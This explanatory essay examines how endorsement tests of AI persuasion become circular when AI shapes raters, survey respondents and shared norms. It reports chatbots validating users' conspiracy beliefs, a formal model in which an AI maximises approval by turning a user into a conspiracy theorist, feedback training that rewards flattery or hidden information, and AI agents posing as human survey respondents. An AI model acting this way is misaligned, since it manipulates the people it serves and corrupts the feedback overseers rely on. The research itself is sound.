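# Judging AI persuasion when AI has shaped the raters and the norms

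## What is an endorsement test, and how does it become circular?

In an endorsement test, an influence on a person counts as acceptable if someone approves of it. The approval can come from the person whose mind changed, an outside rater, or society at large through its shared standards of fair dealing. People use such tests all the time, as when a patient says a year later that she is glad her doctor pressed her to stop smoking.

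Researchers and companies now apply the same test to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models talk with enormous numbers of people about health, money, politics and marriage, and they sometimes change people's minds. Whoever gives the approval must rely on standards that the model being judged, or others like it, may already have altered. If so, the test is circular because its result depends partly on the AI influence it is meant to judge.

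### How human ratings train and test a language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. Developers then adjust it to be more useful, using people's judgements of its answers. A rater is anyone a developer or researcher pays or asks to make these judgements. Annotators, labelers and crowd workers are all kinds of rater.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers and then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. A gap of zero means either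 answer is equally likely to be preferred, and a gap of one means a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. OpenAI then trained the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The cycle can repeat, with raters ranking the improved model's answers.

Raters also decided whether the whole thing had worked. The main measure of success was how often they preferred the new model's answers, and they preferred those of the largest InstructGPT to those of its predecessor GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Methods have moved on since 2022, and developers now also train models on synthetic data generated from written specifications. But human feedback still plays "a central role", according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

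Most of this work has no answer key. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier experiment with the method, noted that its questions to raters lacked an unambiguous ground truth (the labels that researchers treat as correct when they score a system), and that even careful raters who understood the task the same way often disagreed. The usual remedy is to pool opinions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers' judgements from 72% to 77%. Pooling helps when raters are unlikely to make the same mistake.

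The final evaluation in the 2019 experiment drew on the same pool of raters who had supplied the training data, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls "perilous". A good score in such an evaluation shows that the model has fitted the raters, but not whether their judgements capture what anyone cares about. Ouyang and colleagues partly answered this worry by hiring separate raters who had produced no training data, and these raters liked the new models about as much as the original contractors did. This rules out a model that suits only the 40 original contractors, but it can't rule out one that suits something both groups have in common, and they came from the same vendors. In both experiments, the developers trained the model to fit the raters' judgements. A more troubling kind of circularity arises when the model's influence changes those judgements to fit the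 model.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Most writers on AI influence want to permit persuasion and forbid manipulation, so they need to distinguish the two. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) do so by the process used to influence the listener. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up under the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction and stresses that manipulation often works covertly. On the process view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails or leaves them no worse off. The EU's AI Act focuses on outcomes instead. Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities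 only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out.

Other definitions include approval directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs". *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, says manipulation is wrong because it displaces the user's "reflective interests". *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, counts a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". All of these are endorsement tests, or close relatives. The reflective versions are more demanding than a thumbs-up button, and harder to run, because they depend on what someone would say after thinking it over.

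Manipulation can be defined without relying on anyone's approval of the influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) sets out the indifference criterion, under which an influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and is not explained by an aim of revealing reasons. A "watch next video" prompt designed to keep people watching is manipulative under this criterion, even if the viewers are content. One advantage of the criterion is that an auditor could apply it in part by looking at what the designers optimised for.

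For conversation, though, someone still has to judge whether a passage gives a reason or plays on fear. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. They checked the model against 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, plus others from experts and their own team. So applying a definition that doesn't mention approval still relied on raters' sense of what counts as an appeal to guilt.

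### Who could be the judge?

The user is the natural first person to ask, because the influence affects their mind and life, and asking shows respect for both. But if the influence worked, it has changed the person who answers.

Sharma and colleagues found people in this position when they used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with distorted beliefs or value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe potential for distorting beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In one group of roughly 50 instances, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the AI had validated, and had acted on them, in some cases ending relationships or losing money. Most expressed continued belief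 rather than regret. In another group of about the same size, users had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and often regretted it immediately ("it wasn't me").

So users themselves recognized the harm when the AI had supplied words, but mostly missed it when the AI had supplied beliefs. The method could detect only regret that users voiced in the same conversation, so some who adopted the beliefs may have changed their minds later. Immediate approval was no better as a warning, since conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms received thumbs-up ratings at above-baseline rates. Users may misjudge their interests, or many people may like deferring to the AI; Sharma and colleagues leave both readings open.

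A third-party rater avoids this particular problem because they were not the target of the influence, and a panel can outvote an eccentric member. Outsiders should also read the conversations instead of only measuring how far people moved, because the size of the effect can reveal little about the method. When Akbulut and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative cues in policy discussions, 30.3% of its responses contained one, against 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs on policy.

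Outside raters know less than the user about what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that a rater who sees only the prompt may misread the intention behind it. AI can also still influence outside raters. They read the persuasive text too, some may consult a chatbot about the answer, and they encounter chatbots in daily life like everyone else.

A rater who marks a passage as "playing on guilt" is applying a rule about guilt that he did not invent. The rule comes from the norms of acceptable persuasion, a society's shared standards for which ways of changing minds are fair and which are manipulative. For example, a car dealer may praise the engine but may not wind back the mileage. These norms are a third standard for judging persuasion, after the user's judgment and the rater's. They seem more reliable because they are older than any one conversation, and winning over one user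 or rater does not change them. Anthropic's constitution also appeals to such norms. Shortly after the line about what a person would endorse on reflection, it turns to "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being good for someone, which treats flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive.

Norms exist only through the people who argue, complain, teach and write by them. If AI systems take part in enough of that activity, the norms can drift without any specific act of deception. Population-level circularity occurs when the AI systems being judged have influenced everyone who could judge them and the norms those judges apply, so no living person can judge the systems independently of their influence.

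### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized the problem for a single person in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Others had already noticed that a system trained on feedback can gain by tampering with the source of that feedback. Carroll and colleagues added a general notation for asking which version of a person should do the scoring as that person changes over time.

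The standard model of a decision-making AI, the Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function R that scores each step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that yields the highest total reward. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of reward functions R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs, moods, and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same event can get different scores depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

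In the paper's main example, the AI can at each step either expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His scores are as follows.

| Who scores the step | AI influences Bob | AI does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises real-time approval, so that Bob scores each step as the person he is at that moment. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10H. Influencing him at every step scores −100 on the first, when natural Bob is still the judge, and 100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, influence leads by 100 to 30, and over ten by 800 to 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is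 to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, although nothing in the set-up favours conspiracy theories as such. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to get clicks come close to this objective, because every click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

Letting the original Bob score everything fixes this only if he starts out natural. Each act of influence then always counts as −100, so the AI does nothing. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule makes the AI keep him one. Even if he drifted back to his natural state by chance and no longer wanted the material, the AI would influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because an influenced Bob might ask for more of the same.

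Choosing different numbers may not resolve the conflict between the two Bobs. If natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first step at −1,000, or at whatever figure outweighs all the later approval. But influenced Bob may then raise his own scores in reply, and the two could go on like this indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues doubt that Bob has true values, underlying both versions of him, in a form the AI could use. Recovering them would take either a correct theory of how people's biased and inconsistent feedback relates to what they really want, or a Bob who is fully informed, calm and impartial.

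In a companion example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 once energised. These scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people who want Bob left alone would want Diana nudged. So the scores alone don't determine which self has authority, and approval that arrives only after the influence isn't automatically worthless. Whether circularity invalidates a verdict is a separate question.

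Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an aligned system should maximise. The table gives the policy that each recommends for Bob.

| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Always influence | Pays for making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | Always influence | Ignores every earlier Bob |
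| Initial reward | Bob as he started | Keep him as he started | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Do nothing | Gives up on improving his values; unwanted influence in other examples |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, provided the AI leaves his natural development unchanged | Do nothing | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Keep him as he is now | Less capable; can favour clickbait |
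| Privileged reward | One Bob whom the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | All the Bobs, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Do nothing | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Each of the eight definitions either permits undesirable influence in some example or is too cautious to be very useful. These are toy examples, so they show that each definition can fail, but not how often it would. Still, the problem arises even though the examples assume perfect knowledge of what each version of the person wants, which no real developer has.

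The result also bears on raters, who are in Bob's position for the length of one rating. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human feedback to the final-reward objective, since the rater scores an answer after reading it. Unless developers take special measures, such training can reward answers that win the rater over by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

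### From one person to a population

Carroll and colleagues briefly suggest that their model could describe a whole society whose collective preferences change, but they leave developing the idea to others. Much cruder arithmetic can show what changes with scale. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

A company wants to know whether some persuasive practice of its chatbot is acceptable. It draws 11 people at random from the population and goes by the majority, so six votes are enough. Assume that everyone whom AI has already influenced on the matter approves of the practice and that nobody else does. If p is the influenced share of the population, the chance of approval is the chance that at least six of the 11 come from that share:

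P(approve) = Σ C(11, k) · p<sup>k</sup> · (1 − p)<sup>11−k</sup>, summed over k from 6 to 11.

With 30% of the population influenced, the panel approves the practice about 8% of the time. With 60% influenced, it approves about 75% of the time, even though the practice has not changed. An observer who saw only the panels' verdicts from year to year might reasonably conclude that the chatbot's behavior had improved.

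Hiring more raters makes this worse. If the panel has 101 members instead of 11 and is drawn from a population that is 60% influenced, it approves about 98% of the time. Pooling three raters helped in the summarisation work because their mistakes were at least partly independent. Here the mistake, if it is one, is a shared error, which many raters make together because it has a common cause. Averaging over a bigger panel does not remove that error and only measures more accurately what the population has come to think.

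In real populations, influence comes in degrees, some people would approve of the practice for good reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and some influenced people would object. If the case is more like Diana's than Bob's, the 75% may be the better verdict. Still, the illustration shows why influence is harder to notice across a population than in one person. Bob's friends can see that he has changed, but when 60% of people have changed, most of the friends have too. Noticing the change then requires an unexposed baseline, meaning judgements from people the AI systems in question had not reached, or from before those systems had any influence.

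### Three routes into a rating

The word "influenced" covers several different things that can happen to a panel member, and they call for different remedies.

In delegated rating, the rater has a language model produce the answer and submits it as their own. The panel then has fewer independent judges than members. If six of the 11 members submit the same model's opinion, that opinion decides the outcome, whatever the other five think. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, openly reported using a language model as a judge and validated it against human annotations. But such validation depends on the humans having done their own work, so undisclosed delegation would undermine it too.

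In assisted rating, the rater sees an AI suggestion and then gives their own answer. Often the person who commissioned the ratings supplies the suggestion to save time or catch slips. The rater is still judging, and may well judge better with the help, but may also lean towards the suggestion when it is wrong. The suggestion's effect is fairly easy to study, because an experimenter can withhold it from half the raters and compare the two groups' answers.

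Shaped standards leave no such trace. The rater uses no AI during the task, works carefully and answers sincerely, but applies standards that earlier exposure to AI has altered. Banning chatbots from the rating session would stop delegated and assisted rating, but it would not remove this earlier influence. Withholding AI suggestions from half the raters would not reveal this influence either, since both halves come from the same population and bring the same standards.

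## How often do raters let a language model answer for them?

Estimates of how many crowd workers use a language model to do their task for them range from almost none to more than four in five. Most of this variation comes from where researchers recruited the workers and what task they assigned. Much of the evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, two websites that offer people small paid tasks. MTurk is the older of the two, and Prolific caters mainly to academic researchers.

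### The first estimates, in 2023

In June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 MTurk workers a dollar per text to condense medical research abstracts into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots, so the estimate was probably higher than the rate for crowd work as a whole at the time.

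To estimate how often MTurk workers used a language model, Veselovsky and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into human-written and AI-written. For human examples that no chatbot could have influenced, they used 128 summaries that MTurk workers had written of the same abstracts for a 2019 experiment. For AI examples, they gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and collected 320 summaries. The classifier correctly sorted 99% of the texts held back for testing, and 97% when the abstract was not in its training data. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

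The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-written, and the 33–46% range comes from applying two thresholds to that probability. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50%, and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. With so few summaries, sampling error creates more uncertainty than the choice of threshold. The 95% confidence interval is 20–45% for the lower figure and 31–61% for the higher one.

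Veselovsky and colleagues also checked the classifier against keystroke records, which it had not used. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. Workers pasted something into the other 41, but it was often phrases from the abstract, so pasting alone was weak evidence of chatbot use. However, 13 of the pasted summaries had little text in common with the abstract, and the classifier flagged ten of those. That text came from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot.

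Four to six weeks later, some of the same researchers ran the task on Prolific with 161 workers. They report the results in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), written with co-authors who included a Prolific employee. This time they also corrected for the classifier's mistakes. Let s be the share of AI-written texts that a classifier catches and f the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. If the true share of AI-written texts is π, the classifier will flag

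flagged share = π · s + (1 − π) · f,

and solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

If a classifier catches 90% of AI texts, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 39% of a new batch, the corrected estimate of the AI share is (0.39 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 40%. The Prolific data gave 33.3% by simple counting, 35.4% after correction, and 35.2% by a third method, which averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting texts above a threshold.

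Because all three estimates come from the same classifier, their similarity is weaker support than it appears. If workers had used a different chatbot or heavily edited its output, the classifier's sensitivity, s, would be lower than assumed and all three estimates would be too low. The pasting data are again the better check. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had pasted text and 9% of the others.

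### What happened when researchers tried to stop it

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* also describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine groups. Some workers saw a direct request not to use language models, some saw a vaguer one to summarise "in your own words", and some saw neither. Within each condition, the researchers either left the page alone, showed the abstract as an image, or disabled copying and pasting. Estimated use was 27.6% with no measures and 15.9% with a direct request and the abstract as an image. The vague request made no detectable difference.

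Asking workers afterwards did not reliably identify who had used a model. The researchers flagged 31 people as having used one, based on strict behavioural rules designed to catch only clear cases, but only 11 of them admitted it.

Ordinary quality control won't remove these answers either, and a client who keeps the best-looking work may keep a disproportionate amount of AI work. The summaries that the classifier labelled AI-written kept 40% of the keywords carrying essential information, compared with 31% for those it labelled human-written. Workers who saw the direct request wrote summaries with somewhat fewer of these keywords, so a client who wants human work may have to accept worse work.

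The AI-written summaries were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of how much the texts in a set resemble one another, against 27.1% for the human ones. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found the same pattern with opinions. It compared answers from three surveys that predate ChatGPT with AI-generated answers, and the generated ones were more uniform and more positive, especially about social groups on sensitive questions. This is a problem for rater panels because researchers commonly take agreement between raters as a sign of good data, and raters who all consult the same chatbot will agree very well.

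### Surveys in 2025

Condensing a medical abstract is an unusual task, and later studies looked at ordinary surveys. In a survey for the same paper on open-ended answers, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models for some of their survey work, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. The share of answers that came from a model could be much lower, since this figure includes people who use one only sometimes.

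Studies that recorded behaviour on Prolific found lower rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined keystrokes from 928 participants between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, and compared each flagged answer with the keystrokes by hand. About 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter it. These participants outperformed the others on the studies' tasks by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so here too a quality filter would have kept them.

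*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports the widest gap between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 Americans a survey about privacy and drones. They suspected a participant of using a language model if the person copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted it at the end. By these rules, they suspected 8% of participants in the basic version on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together.

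In another Prolific group, Xu and Malkin explained that they wanted "real opinions of real people" and asked participants to agree to work without AI. The share suspected of using AI fell from four of 50 people (8%) to none of 50, but the difference was not statistically significant. A standard 95% interval around four in 50 runs from about 2% to 19%, so the request may have worked very well or not at all.

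Disabling copy and paste on MTurk evidently didn't get everyone to write a thoughtful answer. Xu and Malkin judged that at least 27.5% of participants in that group may still have used a model. They also found that 29.4% of the group's responses, possibly including some from those same participants, were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

Xu and Malkin did not know for certain who had used a model. Their rules also count people who wrote a sincere answer and had a chatbot fix the grammar, even though those people did not delegate the rating. In the groups where pasting was possible, 41 of the 46 suspects came from MTurk, so comparing suspects with everyone else is nearly the same as comparing MTurk with Prolific.

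The most striking result about norms is that the suspects were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules for the data. If a company used the survey to find out what people accept, the suspects' answers would make its practices look more acceptable. It's unclear whether that leniency came from language models, from random clicking, or from whatever else sets MTurk's workers apart.

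Researchers who run such studies often can't tell which answers AI wrote. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some researchers had missed them. The 44 most often mentioned an AI-like style and unusually fast completion as clues (28 researchers each).

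How quickly a rater finishes is a doubtful sign of whether they used a language model. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using one took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference could be chance. In the 2023 experiment, workers who admitted using a model had finished about 22% faster. Nine of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

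### Agents that fill in the whole survey

In all these studies, a person moved text back and forth between the survey and the model. An AI agent can open a web page, read the questions and answer them unaided. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described such an agent and argued that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) summarises his paper. Standard quality checks can fail to catch these agents.

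*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (April 2026) reports the results of an automated check for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The check flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on any other platform. Even on MTurk, the flagged answers were poor and looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models.

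Prolific built the check, paid for the study and employs its lead author. In a trial, the check caught all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific has not released the tool to other researchers. The trial also used well-known commercial chatbots and one of Prolific's own agents, so it can't show how well the check would catch an agent built to avoid it. Any agent that the check misses is counted as a person in the results.

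Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, defended the platforms, arguing that Westwood and others had failed to distinguish between people who get help with answers, agents that complete a single survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate in a panel without human involvement. The last kind would need a credible account history and would have to evade checks across many surveys, and nobody had shown that this was happening at scale. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

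Later reports are less reassuring. CloudResearch, which also supplies survey participants, had said it had found no fully autonomous agents on its platforms, but in *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson writes for the company that it has now found some. In October 2026, *PNAS* published a cross-platform study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) say in their commentary on the study, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, that agents posing as people are already corrupting survey data, and that ordinary participants send them, hoping to earn a few dollars. They give the example of a survey about shampoo, which an agent can answer fluently and at length without ever having used shampoo.

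A simple request for human answers may deter AI agents better than it deters people. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents through their drone survey 270 times. Gemini's agent refused every time. Claude completed more than half of the basic surveys but refused all 30 that asked for human answers, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of its 30. When Claude or Perplexity's agent finished a survey that asked about AI use, it nearly always disclosed that AI was used. Newer agents may behave differently, and a participant can choose one that is less likely to refuse or disclose.

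### Contractors who rate for AI companies

AI companies now hire far more raters than the 40 or so contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, often through intermediaries. One of these, Mercor, took on over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's January 2026 story *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The company makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman said it had caught some doing so.

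*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September, reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their work for using AI to do it. Cox had seen internal documents and spoken to three contractors, two of whom said that people had been fired. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, one contractor said that colleagues use AI "all the time". Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, so even many dismissals could come from a small share of them. The reporting shows that some contractors who train leading models delegate their work to AI, and that companies punish it, but it doesn't give a rate.

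Enforcement is hard. The internal rules instruct people who audit contractors' work not to use AI detectors, described there as unreliable, and to look instead for overall patterns such as repetitive phrasing, many em dashes and very fast work. Only speed would help auditors when a contractor merely clicks on the better of two answers. In one project that 404 Media described, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies, including for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). That is close to judging whether an influence on someone was acceptable.

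Such ratings can also be unreliable for reasons other than delegation. Another contractor told 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

### Written answers and verdicts

Nearly all of these studies measured written answers. An endorsement test usually needs a verdict, such as a rating from one to five of how manipulative a message is, and no study here measured how often raters let a language model give that verdict. This kind of rating work is not rare. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 58 of the 100 experienced researchers had used crowd workers to evaluate the output of models.

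Raters could well use a language model less often for verdicts than for written answers, because a click takes less effort than a paragraph. Xu and Malkin's data tentatively suggest that people who use AI for written answers may still answer multiple-choice questions themselves. Their survey included a multiple-choice question to check whether people had understood an explanation. Current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, against 91% of the others. The roughly one third of suspected users who got it wrong almost certainly answered it themselves.

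On the other hand, a rater who judges persuasion may have to read a long conversation first, and pasting it into a chatbot takes seconds. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicted that delegation would spread to multiple-choice tasks as models improved. Models have since improved a great deal, but nobody has published a measurement of how often workers delegate these tasks.

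Even a low rate of delegation could change a verdict. In the earlier example, a panel of 11 votes on a chatbot's persuasive practice. Suppose that raters who do their own work approve it 40% of the time, and that everyone who delegates submits the same model's approval. With no delegation, the panel has about a 25% chance of approving the practice. That chance rises to about 36% if each rater has an 8% chance of delegating, as on Prolific in 2025, and to about 75% if the rate is one third, as it was for summaries in 2023. At MTurk's rate of 84%, approval is nearly certain. The example assumes a divided public and a model with a fixed view. Delegation changes little when most people already agree with the model.

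### Scoring raters without an answer key

Classifiers need text, so they can't check multiple-choice labels. For these, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed a method based on peer prediction, a family of techniques that score people by how well their answers predict one another's, without needing to know the correct answer. Ordinary peer prediction fails when many workers copy the same chatbot, because their answers predict one another's perfectly. The new method rewards only the agreement that the chatbot's answers can't explain.

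The client first has a language model answer the same questions, or a sample of them, and groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, the method checks how often a worker gives the same answer as a colleague to the same question. It then subtracts how often the worker's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different question in the group. For two possible answers, the expected score within a group is

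score = P(same answer, same question) − P(same answer, different questions).

The final score averages over the groups and gives larger groups more weight. The subtraction removes any credit for giving the same answer regardless of the question. If 95% of the comments are harmless, a worker who always clicks "harmless" will agree with colleagues very often, but will agree just as often on mismatched questions and so score zero.

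Suppose raters judge ten passages that a model has called fair. Ben thinks passages 1 to 4 are manipulative. Ana thinks 1, 2, 3 and 5 are. Cal submits the model's answers without reading the passages. Dora reads every passage carefully and concludes that all ten are fair. For simplicity, we compare everyone with Ben.

| Rater | Passages called manipulative | Matches Ben on the same passage | Matches Ben on mismatched passages | Score |
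| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
| Cal | None | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Dora | None | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Ana's 52% is the agreement rate expected by chance when two people each call 40% of passages manipulative (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). She and Ben agree far more often than that, so they must be responding to something in the passages that the model's answers don't capture. Cal earns nothing, as intended. A second copier wouldn't help him, because the two would agree on every pair of passages, matched or mismatched, and the difference would still be zero.

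Dora did the work and also scores zero. Her answers are identical to Cal's, so any formula that uses only the answers must give them the same score. She can raise her score only by disagreeing with the model on the same passages as her colleagues. She would have scored 0.12 if she had called passage 1 manipulative, as Ben did, but −0.08 if she had instead objected to passage 7, where Ben saw no problem.

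This would be a minor injustice if clients used the scores only to investigate suspicious workers, but using them to exclude workers can distort the result more than the cheating does. The three honest raters answered "manipulative" in 8 of their 30 judgements, or 27%. Including Cal's copied answers lowers the figure to 20%. If the client discards everyone who scored zero, only Ana and Ben remain and the figure rises to 40%. When a chatbot rates its own persuasion as fair, filtering an endorsement test this way removes honest people who approve of the chatbot along with the cheats.

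Zhang and colleagues tested the method by mixing simulated cheats into two sets of real labels. One set contained judgements of whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained over 10,000 comparisons between two models' answers, the same kind of judgement used to train chatbots. They measured how often a randomly chosen original worker would outscore a randomly chosen cheat. When the cheats used GPT-4, this was 85% for the comparisons, against 70% for the best older method. For toxicity the gain was much smaller, 91% against 89%. Some of the original workers still scored below the average cheat. Zhang and colleagues had to assume that the original labels were honest, so these workers may already have been cheating. They may also have had hard questions or been more like Dora.

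The method also requires a good guess about which model the cheating workers use. If the client checks against one model and the workers copy another, the copied answers will still agree with each other in some ways that the client's model can't explain, and the workers get credit for that agreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker against several candidate models and keeping the lowest score. This would catch more cheating, but honest workers would also be more likely to match one of the models by coincidence.

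Cal and Dora differ in what they did during the task, which their answers can't show. Keystroke logs reveal little when raters only tick boxes. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recordings as a last resort. These would show Dora reading and Cal copying, but they would intrude somewhat on both raters' privacy.

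## What happens to verdicts when raters see AI suggestions?

Raters who see a language model's suggestion usually adopt it, often on questions they would have answered differently on their own. They do this even though, unlike raters who delegate the whole answer, they are free to overrule it.

### Three ways of showing a suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 raters, who produced over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, raters read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. They ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "family and friends" when relatives had influenced someone's health decision. People can reasonably disagree about many of these labels, and raters' agreement in a trial run was low to medium.

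Five raters labelled each excerpt. A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen. One saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the suggested answers highlighted in colour.

In the control group, which saw no suggestions, a majority of the five raters gave 40% of the labels that GPT-4 gave. With suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five raters gave rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

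Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI changed little. Those who were told found the suggestions about as helpful as the other groups did, and uptake differed by at most six percentage points across the three displays.

Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions also showed none of the usual signs of careless work. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 in the control group, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how good the suggestions were. They failed comprehension checks no more often than the control group and felt more confident in their answers.

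The suggestions also changed what the labels showed about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for health decisions, appearing in four of 200 excerpts. With text suggestions, it appeared in 19, so an analyst could have concluded that evidence mattered far more to these people than unaided readers thought.

The control group's labels aren't necessarily right, because twenty labels are a lot to keep in mind and a suggestion may remind a rater of one that fits. The suggestions moved raters' labels a long way towards GPT-4's, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of that movement was an improvement.

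### Experts, and raters who stop saying "I don't know"

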